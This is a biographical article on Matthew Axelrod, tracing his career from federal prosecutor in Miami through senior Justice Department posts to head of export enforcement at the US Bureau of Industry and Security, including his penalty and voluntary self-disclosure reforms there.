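# Matthew Axelrod: from federal prosecutor to head of US export enforcement

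## Early career and the Miami prosecutions

Matthew S. Axelrod is an American lawyer and former federal prosecutor who ran export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from January 2022 to January 2025. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and issues licenses to export them. Those goods include the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and the BIS agents Axelrod oversaw investigate the smuggling of these chips to China. He is now a defence lawyer and partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, where he co-chairs the sanctions and export enforcement practice.

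Axelrod came to export enforcement late in his career. The dates below come mostly from Gibson Dunn, the Bureau of Industry and Security's official biography *Matthew S. Axelrod*, and LittleSis, an online database of people in business and government.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Law clerk to two federal judges |
| 2003–2009 | Assistant US Attorney (federal prosecutor), Miami |
| 2009–2013 | Justice Department headquarters: Senior Counsel in the Criminal Division, then Associate Deputy Attorney General |
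| From early 2014 | Partner, Cohen Milstein (law firm) |
| 2015–2017 | Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General, chief aide to the department's second-ranking official |
| 2017–2021 | Partner, Linklaters (law firm), on leave from autumn 2020 |
| 2021 | Senior Counselor at the Justice Department, then Special Counsel in the White House Counsel's Office |
| January 2022–January 2025 | Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, BIS |
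| Since then | Partner, Gibson Dunn |

### How export controls work

Export controls are legal limits on sending listed goods, software and technology to certain countries, buyers or uses. They are hard to get right because the same object can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Axelrod illustrated this at an online talk in February 2022, transcribed in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022). He showed a circuit board carrying graphics processors, the type of chip behind most modern AI. He explained that such a chip makes games look lifelike in a child's Xbox, but that the Chinese government can also use it to build AI surveillance tools for repressing the Uyghurs. Inspecting the chip alone doesn't reveal which use is intended, so the law has to cover the buyer and the use as well.

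One side of BIS writes the export rules and decides who gets a licence. The other side, which Axelrod ran, pursues people who break the rules. He had 170 of the bureau's staff of about 400. By his count, US exporters had sent out 32 million shipments of dual-use goods the year before, or close to 190,000 for each person on his staff. His office could not check them all, so it used intelligence and other data to choose its targets.

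BIS narrows the field partly with the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the bureau often refuses. Axelrod called it "essentially a blacklist" and said it had about 500 Chinese names on it. A listed buyer can get around it by having somebody else place the order. This is a form of diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or country, often through front companies or third countries. At the talk, Axelrod gave the example of a scheme that used a shell company in Bulgaria to get radiation-hardened chips, which have defence uses, to Russia.

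The Bulgarian case also led to both kinds of enforcement available to the US government, administrative and criminal. BIS fined a company nearly $500,000 under its own power to impose civil penalties and export bans. Three people faced criminal indictments, which the Justice Department handles because BIS agents can investigate crimes but only federal prosecutors can take them to court. Only criminal cases can lead to prison. Axelrod mentioned a 42-month sentence for someone who had sent military raiding craft to China so that manufacturers there could copy them. For the first thirteen months of the Biden administration, he counted 51 criminal convictions, won jointly with other agencies, 44 orders barring people from exporting, and 22 administrative settlements.

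At Axelrod's nomination hearing, Senator Pat Toomey, then the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said that "export controls are only as good as their enforcement" (Toomey (2021), in *Opening Statement*). Axelrod pointed out a problem that enforcement cannot solve. If the United States restricts a product that its allies still sell, buyers switch suppliers, so American industry loses the sale and the buyers still get the technology. He still thought it right for the US to act alone in some cases, such as when a foreign government uses the goods to abuse human rights.

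### Education, clerkships and a gap

Axelrod had no background in export enforcement when he started out, and he said at the Silverado talk that a decade earlier he had not known much about BIS. He was a founding corps member of City Year, a service programme that helped inspire AmeriCorps, its federal counterpart. He graduated from Amherst College in 1992 and from Yale Law School in 1997, where he was Notes Editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. He then clerked for two judges, helping them with research and drafting: Ralph K. Winter Jr. on the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit (1997–1998) and Janet C. Hall on the federal trial court in Connecticut (1998–1999).

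The biographies of Axelrod from BIS, Gibson Dunn and LittleSis all omit the four years between his second clerkship and 2003. He was probably practising law. Gibson Dunn credits him with over 25 years of enforcement, defence and crisis work, but at most 23 years have passed since 2003, so some of that work came earlier unless the firm is rounding up.

In 2003 Axelrod joined the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, the federal prosecutors' office in Miami. In his *Opening Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2021), he presented this experience to senators as good preparation for export enforcement. He argued that Miami's place in international commerce, "both licit and illicit", had given the office's work an international side, and he cited two of his cases.

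### The founders of the Cali Cartel

The first was against Miguel and Gilberto Rodriguez-Orejuela, the brothers who founded and led the Cali Cartel in Colombia. US officials believed the cartel had at one time supplied roughly 80 percent of the cocaine in the United States. The investigation began in August 1991, when over 12 tonnes of cocaine turned up at Miami's port inside a shipment of concrete posts, according to the Department of Justice's *Cali Cartel Leaders Plead Guilty to Drug and Money Laundering Conspiracy Charges* (2006). Axelrod arrived in Miami twelve years later.

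Colombia captured and jailed the brothers in 1995. At the time, Colombian law barred the country from extraditing its citizens, a ban it lifted in 1997 under US pressure (WISH-TV, *Leader of now-defunct Colombian drug cartel dies in US jail*). Meanwhile, the brothers kept running the business from prison through Miguel's son, William Rodriguez-Abadia.

In December 2003 the Miami office announced charges against the brothers, the son and eight others. The Department of Justice's *Cali Cartel Leaders Indicted* (2003) lists four counts of conspiracy: to import cocaine, to possess it with intent to distribute, to launder money and to obstruct justice. Under the obstruction count, prosecutors alleged that cartel members had ordered witnesses killed and had bought the silence of others by paying their legal fees and putting money in their prison accounts. The indictment also sought forfeiture of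 $2.1 billion.

Colombia extradited Gilberto in December 2004 and Miguel in March 2005. A separate indictment in New York, described in the Department of Justice's *Cali Cartel Leader Extradited to the United States* (2005), charged both men with laundering their profits through pharmaceutical companies, including a chain of more than 400 pharmacies across Colombia.

The case never reached a jury. William Rodriguez-Abadia pleaded guilty in March 2006, received more than 21 years, and agreed to testify against his father and uncle. The brothers then made their own deal to spare other relatives from charges, as Weaver (2020) reported in the *Miami Herald*. Adam Szubin, who ran the Treasury Department's sanctions office, emphasized the pressure from sanctions instead. In the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Press Conference Announcing Guilty Pleas by Cali Cartel*, he said Treasury had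 blacklisted over 700 people and entities as fronts for the brothers. Colombian banks and businesses had then cut them off too, a condition known in Colombia as "civil death". Szubin was praising his own office, but the terms of the deal partly support his account, since they included the family's removal from the blacklist.

On 26 September 2006 the brothers, aged 62 and 67, pleaded guilty to conspiring to import cocaine, and Judge Federico Moreno sentenced each of them to 30 years the same day. The sentences were based on their conduct after Colombia lifted its extradition ban. In November they also pleaded guilty to the New York charge, according to the DEA's *Cali Cartel Leaders Plead Guilty To Laundering Cocaine Proceeds* (2006). The government had promised to recommend that any New York sentence be served at the same time as the Miami one. Under a separate agreement, 28 relatives gave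 up their claims to the family businesses worldwide and everything they owned in the United States. In return, prosecutors did not pursue obstruction and money laundering charges against six of them.

The brothers also accepted a forfeiture judgment for the full $2.1 billion. R. Alexander Acosta, the US Attorney in Miami, told reporters that the sum was based on the more than 200,000 kilograms of cocaine the brothers had admitted to trafficking, and that it was "more than sufficient" to cover whatever assets the cartel had left. Those assets may have been worth much less than $2.1 billion. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales expected a substantial part of them to be found in Colombia and to go to the Colombian state.

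Gibson Dunn lists the conviction of the two founders among Axelrod's prosecutions. In 2006, the Justice Department credited Axelrod and five other Miami prosecutors (Ed Ryan, Richard Gregorie, Lisa Hirsch, Alison Lehr and Laurence Bardfeld) but did not describe what each had done. In its 2003 announcement, the department had named only Bardfeld. Axelrod joined the office that year, so he probably came onto the case after the indictment. By then the office had prosecuted almost 100 other people in the same investigation.

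### Carlos and Elsa Alvarez

Axelrod described the defendants in the second case to the Senate as "a husband-and-wife team who were spying for the Cuban Intelligence Service", without naming them. They were Carlos Alvarez, a psychology professor at Florida International University in Miami, and his wife Elsa, a counsellor there.

When the couple first appeared in court in January 2006, another prosecutor, Brian Frazier, said that Carlos had worked for Cuba since 1977 and Elsa since 1982, and that they had used encryption and short-wave radio to communicate with their handlers, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Professor, wife accused of spying for Cuba* (2006). They were charged with acting as agents of a foreign government without registering, which carried up to ten years in prison, as LawFuel reported from the US Attorney's announcement. The couple reported mainly on Miami's Cuban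 exiles, the centre of opposition to Fidel Castro.

Both then pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Carlos admitted conspiring to become an unregistered foreign agent, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. Elsa admitted knowing of his activities and failing to report them, which carried a maximum of three (CBS News' *Florida Couple Admits They Spied For Cuba*). Axelrod's later description of a spying couple fits Carlos, who admitted supplying information to Cuban intelligence for nearly 30 years, as the NZ Herald reported, but it goes further than Elsa's conviction for concealing what her husband did. Prosecutors had alleged that she also worked as an agent but apparently stopped in the 1990s.

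Axelrod's work is better documented here than in the Cali case because he argued for the government at the sentencing on 27 February 2007 and AFP (2007) quoted him. The defence said Carlos Alvarez had passed on no secrets, little more than gossip and public information, and had hoped to promote dialogue between the exiles and Cuba. "This is not idle chit-chat," Axelrod replied. He said Cuban intelligence had given Alvarez assignments, and that carrying them out was "classic intelligence work" that had done "incalculable harm".

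Axelrod could offer only modest examples. Material recovered from a computer in the Alvarez home showed that Carlos had written reports on the business ventures of the university's president and had discussed a redacted US report on telecommunications in Cuba. Axelrod argued that the computer held only a fraction of what Cuba had received, so nobody could measure the damage. That was reasonable, given that the relationship had been secret for thirty years, but it meant asking the judge to punish harm that the government could not show. The plea did not depend on proof of harm, because the crime was working covertly for a foreign government, whatever the information was worth.

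Judge K. Michael Moore was not persuaded by the defence and said that "good motive is never an excuse for criminal conduct". He gave Carlos the maximum of five years, as prosecutors had recommended. He also gave Elsa the maximum, three years, although prosecutors had asked for only 21 months.

### From the courtroom to headquarters

Axelrod tried nineteen felony cases before juries in Miami, about three a year, according to Gibson Dunn. An older biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association that hosted him on a panel, gives a similar figure of "nearly twenty" cases tried to verdict, but speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so it may not be independent confirmation. The nineteen do not include the two cases he chose to tell the Senate about, because the defendants, the Rodriguez-Orejuela brothers and the Alvarezes, all pleaded guilty.

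After six years he went to Washington as what he called a "career detailee", a civil servant on loan to headquarters, not a political appointee. He first worked as Senior Counsel to the Assistant Attorney General for the Criminal Division. In March 2011 he became an Associate Deputy Attorney General, one of the aides who help the Deputy Attorney General oversee the department.

Axelrod described that second job as overseeing the department's criminal enforcement work. The Federalist Society biography lists his area as the Criminal and Tax Divisions, the FBI, the firearms bureau ATF and the US Attorneys' Offices, including his former office. He advised the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General on the biggest white-collar cases and on investigations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who defraud it. He also managed the department's campaign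 against healthcare fraud and was its main contact with the Department of Health and Human Services on the subject. His work now focused on companies rather than the drug traffickers and foreign agents of his Miami years. He stayed in the post until December 2013.

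## The Deputy Attorney General's office, private practice and the return in 2021

Axelrod spent just over a year at Cohen Milstein, a Washington firm that sues companies on behalf of plaintiffs. In February 2015 he returned to the Justice Department as Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General (PADAG). He was chief aide to the Deputy Attorney General, Sally Yates, a career prosecutor.

He directly supervised 25 lawyers and helped oversee a workforce of 113,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. His influence over most of those people depended on their understanding that he spoke for Yates. Gibson Dunn says his duties included overseeing all significant settlements with companies, managing crises, and dealing with Congress and the White House. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Official Who Walked Off Job Says Agency Already Changing* (2017), Axelrod compared the job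 to being in-house counsel for a large institution, in this case the Justice Department.

Yates's best-known policy from those years was her September 2015 memo on corporate crime, usually called the Yates memo. She told prosecutors to give a company credit for cooperating only if it handed over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. She wanted to keep responsible executives from going free while their companies paid a fine. Axelrod must have dealt with the policy often, since he oversaw the big corporate settlements, but neither his BIS biography nor his Gibson Dunn biography credits him with helping to write it.

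### The call about the Clinton Foundation

In the summer of 2016, while Hillary Clinton was running for president, the FBI had an open investigation into her family's charity, the Clinton Foundation, which it had not publicly confirmed. On 12 August the principal associate deputy attorney general telephoned Andrew McCabe, the FBI's deputy director, to discuss it. The main account comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Report of Investigation of Certain Allegations Relating to Former FBI Deputy*, issued in April 2018. The report gives the caller's title but not his name. Former FBI and Justice Department officials told The Washington Times (2018) that it was Axelrod, and since he held the post from February 2015 to January 2017, it was almost certainly him.

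McCabe told investigators that the principal associate deputy attorney general was concerned about FBI agents taking steps during the campaign that outsiders might notice. McCabe said he pushed back by asking, "are you telling me that I need to shut down a validly predicated ..." A predicated investigation is one with enough factual basis for the FBI to open it. He called the conversation "very dramatic" and said he had never had a similar confrontation with a senior department official.

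The *Wall Street Journal* had published a fuller version on 30 October 2016, attributing the call to an unnamed senior official. In that version, the caller was "very pissed off" that agents in New York were still openly pursuing the foundation, and he pressed McCabe to explain why the FBI was chasing a matter the department considered dormant. McCabe answered that agents could continue if they avoided overt methods that needed the department's approval. When he asked about shutting the investigation down, the official paused and then said, "Of course not."

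Both men told the inspector general that the newspaper had described the call accurately. But the caller thought the FBI was trying to "spin" the conversation as evidence of political interference, "which was totally unfair".

A week before that article, the *Journal* had reported that a political committee run by Virginia's governor, Terry McAuliffe, an ally of the Clintons, and the state Democratic Party had together given nearly $675,000 to the 2015 state senate campaign of McCabe's wife. The same reporter was now preparing a story that McCabe had ordered agents to "stand down" on the foundation. McCabe authorised two aides to tell the reporter about the August call because it was his best example of standing up to the department. The public therefore heard McCabe's side of the conversation, released when he needed to defend himself.

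In his April 2018 report, the inspector general made misconduct findings only against McCabe, and none against the caller. He found that McCabe had lacked candour about the disclosure on four occasions, three of them under oath, and had broken media policy by revealing a continuing investigation to advance his own interests "at the expense of Department leadership".

Critics still saw interference. James Wedick, who investigated corruption for the FBI, told the Washington Times that in 35 years at the bureau he had never had a call from the Justice Department about one of his cases. Hans von Spakovsky, a former department official at the conservative Heritage Foundation, said that the head of the Criminal Division should have made any such inquiry. He also doubted that Axelrod would have called without consulting Yates. Bob Goodlatte, the Republican who then chaired the House Judiciary Committee,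 asked Attorney General Jeff Sessions to investigate. According to The Washington Times (2020), Goodlatte wrote that, at worst, the caller had tried to influence the case illegally "for purely partisan purposes". The newspaper could not establish whether the department ever looked into it. At a Georgetown conference in April 2018, Yates and Axelrod declined to answer questions from a reporter for The Washington Times (2018) about the call.

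Axelrod explained the policy behind his concern to investigators for the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (June 2018). He said the department's "policy, procedure, and tradition" was to avoid overt steps in the run-up to an election. Numerous witnesses confirmed that agents on the Clinton Foundation case were told not to take any. Yates said that they could still gather records and do other covert work, and that the department would look at the matter again after the vote.

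Axelrod added that officials had cited the same policy to the FBI during its investigation of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Yates recalled at least one long discussion with McCabe about keeping that investigation out of public view because it could hurt Trump. This is the best evidence against a partisan motive, since the policy protected Clinton's opponent in that case.

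It does not account for everything in the call. If the caller asked why the FBI was still pursuing a dormant matter, he was questioning whether the case was worth pursuing as well as when to pursue it. The call came 88 days before the election, and the department had no written rule on how early the caution should begin. The inspector general later recommended that the department consider writing guidance. Still, McCabe asked the caller directly whether he wanted the investigation shut down, and by both men's accounts the caller said no.

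### The Comey letter

Eleven weeks later Axelrod made a similar argument to the FBI and lost. The dispute was over a separate investigation, into Clinton's use of a private email server as Secretary of State. James Comey, the FBI director, had announced in July 2016 that the bureau was recommending no charges. In September, agents investigating the former congressman Anthony Weiner found that his laptop held many emails belonging to his wife, Huma Abedin, a longtime Clinton aide. On 27 October, twelve days before the election, Comey decided to seek a warrant to search them and to tell Congress about it.

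Comey had his chief of staff, James Rybicki, call Axelrod rather than calling Yates or Loretta Lynch, the Attorney General, himself. Axelrod told the inspector general that his reaction was "surprise, concern, dismay". He told Rybicki that the letter would go against the department's practice on overt steps close to an election and on discussing investigations with Congress. When Rybicki said that Comey felt obliged to correct a false impression that the case was closed, Axelrod asked where Comey had promised Congress an update. Rybicki pointed to the "overall tenor" of Comey's testimony.

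Their memories of these calls differ in places. Rybicki said Axelrod had accepted that the letter would not technically violate department policy, but Axelrod said he had told Rybicki it would violate "our policies and procedures and traditions". Both may be right, because the norm on elections was unwritten. Axelrod also recalled Rybicki saying that silence would not be "survivable" for Comey, a phrase Rybicki did not remember using. Lynch and Yates remembered the phrase too, but Lynch had heard it from Axelrod, and Yates probably had as well. Comey didn't recall putting it that way but was sure he had said something about deserving to be fired if he concealed the emails.

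Lynch had the authority to order Comey not to send the letter, but Axelrod did not remember anyone arguing that she should. He saw three possible outcomes, all bad. Comey might obey, which could expose Lynch to an investigation for obstructing Congress, he might send the letter anyway, in which case she would have to fire him, or he might resign. Lynch and Yates also decided against calling Comey because they feared that he or others would see it as pressure. Instead, they had Axelrod pass on their strong view that the letter should not go out.

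Rybicki told Comey that the department thought the letter was "a bad idea". Comey took this as advice he was free to reject. He told the inspector general that he would have obeyed an order, and that he thought Lynch and Yates were taking "kind of a cowardly way out".

Axelrod said he had thought a lot afterwards about whether a direct conversation would have conveyed the message more clearly. He concluded that he had been clear, and Comey's account supports him. But Comey could not learn from Axelrod how far Lynch would go to stop him, because she had not decided to stop him. Lynch and Yates did not know that Comey would obey an order, and the inspector general found no evidence that Comey or Rybicki had told them.

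The next day Rybicki and the FBI's general counsel, James Baker, read parts of the draft by phone to Axelrod and George Toscas, a senior career official at the department. Axelrod warned that the opening sentence would produce headlines saying the FBI had reopened the case. He suggested reminding Congress that Comey had promised to look at any new information, and saying the bureau was now doing so. He also wanted the letter to mention that the device belonged to the husband of a former aide, because readers might otherwise think Clinton had hidden something from investigators.

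Axelrod said the FBI ignored both suggestions. Comey remembered the FBI accepting "a lot" of the department's edits and said Axelrod had "added real value", but the inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had taken any of Axelrod's changes. The final letter referred only to "an unrelated case" and did not mention a laptop or its owner. Clinton's lawyer complained that day that it was "tantalizingly ambiguous". On 6 November, two days before the election, Comey announced that the emails had not changed the FBI's conclusions.

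The inspector general concluded that Comey made "a serious error of judgment" in sending the letter, largely because he set aside the norms Axelrod had cited. He also found it "extraordinary" that Comey and the department's two leaders had not spoken to each other about it.

The dispute further soured relations between the Justice Department and the FBI. On 29 October the *Washington Post* reported that Justice officials had warned the FBI against the letter. An FBI official texted McCabe's special counsel, blaming the PADAG for the story. She had already told the *Wall Street Journal* about the August call, and she replied that the *Post* story made her feel "WAY less bad about throwing him under the bus", according to the inspector general's report on McCabe.

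### The travel ban

Yates and Axelrod had both planned to leave when Trump took office. The new administration asked Yates to stay as acting Attorney General until the Senate confirmed Jeff Sessions. Axelrod stayed with her, but they lasted only ten days.

On Friday 27 January 2017, Yates went to the White House to discuss Michael Flynn, the national security adviser. Fortune (2017) reported that she had warned that his contacts with Russia, many of them undisclosed, could leave him compromised. She was on her way to the airport afterwards when Axelrod called. "You're not going to believe this," he said, and told her he had just read online that the president had signed a travel ban. *Why Sally Yates Stood Up to Trump*, a *New Yorker* profile by Lizza (2017), recounts the conversation, and emptywheel's *Curiouser* (2017) quotes the passage.

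This was the first Yates had heard of the order. An hour earlier she had been in the office of the White House counsel, Don McGahn, who had not mentioned it. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had reviewed the order but had been told not to share it with her, even though her department would have to defend it in court.

The order barred refugees and citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries, even permanent residents, from entering the United States (Wendel, *Sally Yates, Ronald Dworkin, and the Best View of the Law*). On Monday 30 January, Yates told the department's lawyers not to defend it. She wrote that the Office of Legal Counsel had considered only a "narrow question", whether the order was lawful on its face and properly drafted (quoted in Reason, *Trump Fires Acting AG Who Refused to Defend Refugee Ban*). Her own duties were wider, she wrote, and she was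 not "convinced that the executive order is lawful" (quoted in Truthdig).

The law professor Jonathan Turley objected that this was too weak a ground for refusing. In *The Case Against Sally Yates* (2020), he pointed out that the question had divided the department's career lawyers and that Yates never declared the order unlawful at the time, although she later did so in a convention speech. He is right about the original wording, which expresses doubt but reaches no conclusion. Others argued that she should have resigned instead. She told the *New Yorker* that she also had an obligation to protect the department's integrity, according to Splinter's *Read Sally Yates' Powerful Defense of Her Refusal to Back Trump's Muslim Ban*.

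Trump fired her that evening. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the White House called her "weak on borders" and replaced her with Dana Boente, the top federal prosecutor in suburban Virginia. Axelrod left the same night.

Axelrod had decided to join Linklaters, a London-based law firm, weeks before he left, although his exit looks like a protest and Bloomberg Law described him in a headline as having walked off the job. In a March 2017 interview with the *New York Times*, which the *Washington Times* later quoted, he said that he and Yates had always expected to stay "for only a short period" and that the ban had come as a surprise. The Senate confirmed Sessions nine days after Yates's dismissal, so Axelrod probably gave up little more than a week in the job.

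### Linklaters and the return to government

Linklaters announced Axelrod's arrival in Washington on 6 March 2017. The firm was building up a practice in white-collar crime, securities fraud and foreign bribery, Field reported in *Legal Business*. Axelrod told Bloomberg Law that a good friend there, Adam Lurie, had helped persuade him to join. The two had overlapped in the Criminal Division.

Axelrod had worked on the plaintiffs' side at Cohen Milstein, but at Linklaters he would defend companies against the department he had just left. He presented this as a continuation of his work as PADAG, where he had spent two years considering how to settle fairly with companies that break the law and how to make sure that problems get found and fixed. He also predicted that Trump's Justice Department would keep prosecuting corporate crime, because "everyone is in favor of" holding companies accountable.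 At Linklaters he ran internal investigations and defended companies and individuals. According to Gibson Dunn, he also came to lead a global business crime and investigations practice, almost certainly at Linklaters, though Gibson Dunn does not name the firm.

In November 2020 Joe Biden's transition team chose Axelrod to help it prepare to take over the Justice Department. The Washington Times again reported on the August 2016 call, along with concerns that Biden was filling the team with partisans. Neither Axelrod nor the Biden campaign responded to the newspaper.

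He rejoined the department on Inauguration Day, 20 January 2021. His two official biographies differ on his role there. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists him as Senior Counselor in the Office of the Deputy Attorney General and mentions only one term as PADAG, from 2015 to 2017. Gibson Dunn says he served as PADAG twice.

Both titles could be correct if Axelrod did the PADAG's job for a time in early 2021. John Carlin, who became PADAG that spring, was acting Deputy Attorney General for the first three months of the administration, so someone else may have filled the post until then, though it is only a guess that Axelrod did. Senior Counselor is the safer title because the bureau published it while he was still in government, and the claim that he served a second term as PADAG comes from a firm that markets his services.

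Later in 2021 he moved to the White House Counsel's Office as Special Counsel, where he advised on domestic and national security matters. He was working there when Biden nominated him to run export enforcement.

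## New rules on penalties and disclosure at BIS

Biden nominated Axelrod in August 2021, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 7 October. He told the committee that he wanted to punish violators heavily and reward companies that complied. Punishing violators also helps compliant companies, which otherwise lose business to competitors willing to make illegal sales. The Senate confirmed him in December, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2022), and he started at the beginning of January 2022. He believed he was the first Senate-confirmed holder of the post in about six years.

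Axelrod's staff was small for its task. In a January 2024 speech, he said he had about 150 agents for the whole country, fewer than the Department of Homeland Security's investigative arm had in Tampa alone (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

BIS agents can detain shipments, and officers posted abroad check whether foreign buyers are using American goods as promised. Axelrod signed the final order in every settlement. He could also issue temporary denial orders, which cut a company off from US exports while an investigation continues. He could not add anyone to the Entity List by himself, because a committee from several departments makes that decision.

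### The war in Ukraine

In an online talk for Silverado Policy Accelerator on 24 February 2022, Axelrod announced reviews of how BIS set penalties, settled cases and handled companies that reported their own violations. He named China as his office's first priority, but Russia invaded Ukraine the same day and soon took up much of the office's time.

By the end of June, the other side of BIS, under Thea Kendler, had issued 12 rules restricting exports to Russia. Axelrod's agents had detained or seized more than 200 shipments worth over $88 million and visited more than 500 American companies with a history of selling to Russia. Axelrod gave these figures in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022).

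Russian airlines flew many aircraft that were subject to US export controls, and flying one into Russia without a licence broke the new rules. Axelrod signed nine temporary denial orders against Russian and Belarusian airlines. For the first time, BIS also published lists of individual planes that it believed had violated the controls. Anyone who then serviced a listed plane or supplied parts for it, even outside the United States, risked breaking US law. Axelrod said the orders "should ground significant numbers" of planes, but he did not say how many had stopped flying. BIS allowed some aircraft to leave Russia so that their Western owners could recover them.

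On 6 June BIS charged the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich with illegally exporting two private planes, together worth an estimated $400 million. This was the first case under a four-day-old rule that made charging letters public as soon as BIS filed them. Previously the letters had stayed secret until the case ended, so the accused had less reason to settle quickly and other companies could not learn from the charges.

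His office also worked with the Treasury Department to give banks a code for marking reports of suspected evasion of the Russia controls. Treasury later added a second code for other countries. Before the codes existed, analysts had to search through all suspicious-activity reports to find the relevant ones. By January 2024 they had reviewed over 500 coded reports and had acted on nearly a fifth of them, in some cases by passing a lead to an agent.

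### The June 2022 memo

Axelrod announced the results of his reviews on 30 June 2022 in a memo to his staff titled *Further Strengthening Our Administrative Enforcement Program*. The memo took effect immediately.

Axelrod wanted higher fines and could get them without a new law. BIS penalty guidelines allow fines up to the legal maximum in "egregious" cases, but at the time they set very low limits for all others. He told his staff to apply the egregious label to every case that deserved it, and to count aggravating facts as consistently as they already counted mitigating ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* quotes his warning that companies without effective compliance programmes would face penalties that "hurt both your reputation and your bottom line".

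He also ended settlements in which a company neither admitted nor denied what it had done. A company now had to admit the facts in return for a reduced penalty. Axelrod argued that other exporters needed to know what had gone wrong so they could avoid the same mistake.

For violations that were too serious for a warning letter but had not seriously harmed national security, BIS would offer settlements without a fine. The company would admit its conduct and accept conditions such as staff training. It would also accept a suspended denial order, an export ban that BIS does not enforce as long as the company keeps to the terms.

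The last change concerned voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company tells the government that it may have broken the rules, usually to earn a lower penalty. BIS would now settle minor disclosures within 60 days by sending either a warning or a letter saying it would take no action. It would assign an agent and a lawyer to each of the more serious ones, and the Justice Department would add its own lawyer in the most serious cases. Axelrod cautioned that a company would also have to disclose to the Justice Department to earn credit under that department's programme.

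In the same speech, Axelrod discussed antiboycott law, which his office also enforced. It bars Americans from supporting a foreign boycott of a friendly country, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, unless the United States has approved the boycott. He said he was considering higher penalties, a new ranking of violations by seriousness, and an end to settlements without admissions of wrongdoing. BIS's *Enforcement Policy Memos* lists a later memo on antiboycott reporting and compliance. Boycott cases kept their own penalty guidelines, but in 2024 BIS allowed staff to count a company's past boycott violations against it in an export case.

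### Making silence expensive

In the first ten months after the June memo, BIS saw no material change in the number of disclosures, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy*. By then Axelrod was also co-leading the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the Justice Department, and he wanted companies to bring him serious cases that his agents would otherwise have to find.

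On 18 April 2023 he issued a second memo, *Clarifying Our Policy Regarding Voluntary Self-Disclosures and Disclosures Concerning Others*. Until then, a company that found a violation and did not report it lost only the penalty reduction for disclosing. Now BIS would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which could raise the penalty. He also encouraged companies to report each other. If a company's tip led to enforcement action, BIS would give it credit in any future case against it, even an unrelated one.

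A third memo, *Further Enhancements to Our Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process*, followed on 16 January 2024 and mostly cut paperwork. Companies could bundle minor violations into one report every quarter, describe them briefly without reviewing the previous five years, and send everything by email. BIS also made it easier to get permission to deal with goods that had left the country illegally. Without permission, a company that knows about the violation may not even store or dispose of the goods.

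Axelrod announced these changes at New York University, where he said the earlier ones were working. BIS had received nearly 80 percent more disclosures of potentially serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in 2022, although the total number of disclosures had stayed at nearly 500. Tips from industry between April and December had risen 33 percent from the year before.

The figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of Axelrod's policies. The 2023 fiscal year began in October 2022, so more than half of it had passed before BIS started penalising companies for not disclosing violations. Companies also had many more rules to follow after the invasion of Ukraine, and BIS decided which disclosures counted as potentially serious. In September 2024 BIS compared the twelve months before the policy announcements with the twelve months after and reported a smaller rise in significant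 disclosures, of nearly 30 percent.

### The September 2024 rule

Axelrod had issued his policies as memos, which a later official could withdraw. He told the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, in *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*, that he wanted them "to be part of the fabric of our federal regulations". BIS announced the rule codifying them on 12 September 2024, and it took effect four days later. Kendler signed it because her side of the bureau issued the regulations. On the day of the announcement, BIS also named Raj Parekh, a federal prosecutor, as its first Chief of Corporate Enforcement, to coordinate large company cases with the Justice Department, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024).

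The rule went further than the memos by removing the low limits on fines in cases that were not egregious. BIS explained in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) that, under the old guidelines, a company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale could be fined no more than $125,000 in such a case, which would do little to deter violations.

Suppose a company sells $10 million of equipment to a buyer on the Entity List without a licence, in a single transaction. Federal law sets the maximum fine at $364,992 (the 2024 figure) or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, so the maximum here is $20 million. Within that limit, BIS starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the sale and whether the case is egregious. The table gives the highest possible base penalty.

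| Type of case | Company discloses | Company does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, old guidelines | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Not egregious, from September 2024 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Egregious | $10 million | $20 million |

BIS then raises or lowers the figure according to the facts of the case. Disclosure therefore halves the starting point but not necessarily the final fine, which can still reach $20 million if the aggravating facts are serious enough. BIS also dropped the fixed percentage discounts for some mitigating facts, such as up to 25 percent for a first offence, because companies had come to treat them as entitlements.

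In non-egregious cases, the new limits are forty times the old ones, but the limit for a company that stays silent is still twice the limit for one that discloses. If fines were all that mattered and BIS always charged the maximum base penalty, a company that thought it had less than an even chance of getting caught would still do better to keep quiet. Axelrod's April 2023 changes made silence riskier. The aggravating factor raised the likely fine, and the credit for tips raised the chance that a competitor would report the company.

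### Seagate

On 19 April 2023, the day after Axelrod's second memo, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It was the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed outside a joint settlement with other agencies. The sales had ended before Axelrod took office.

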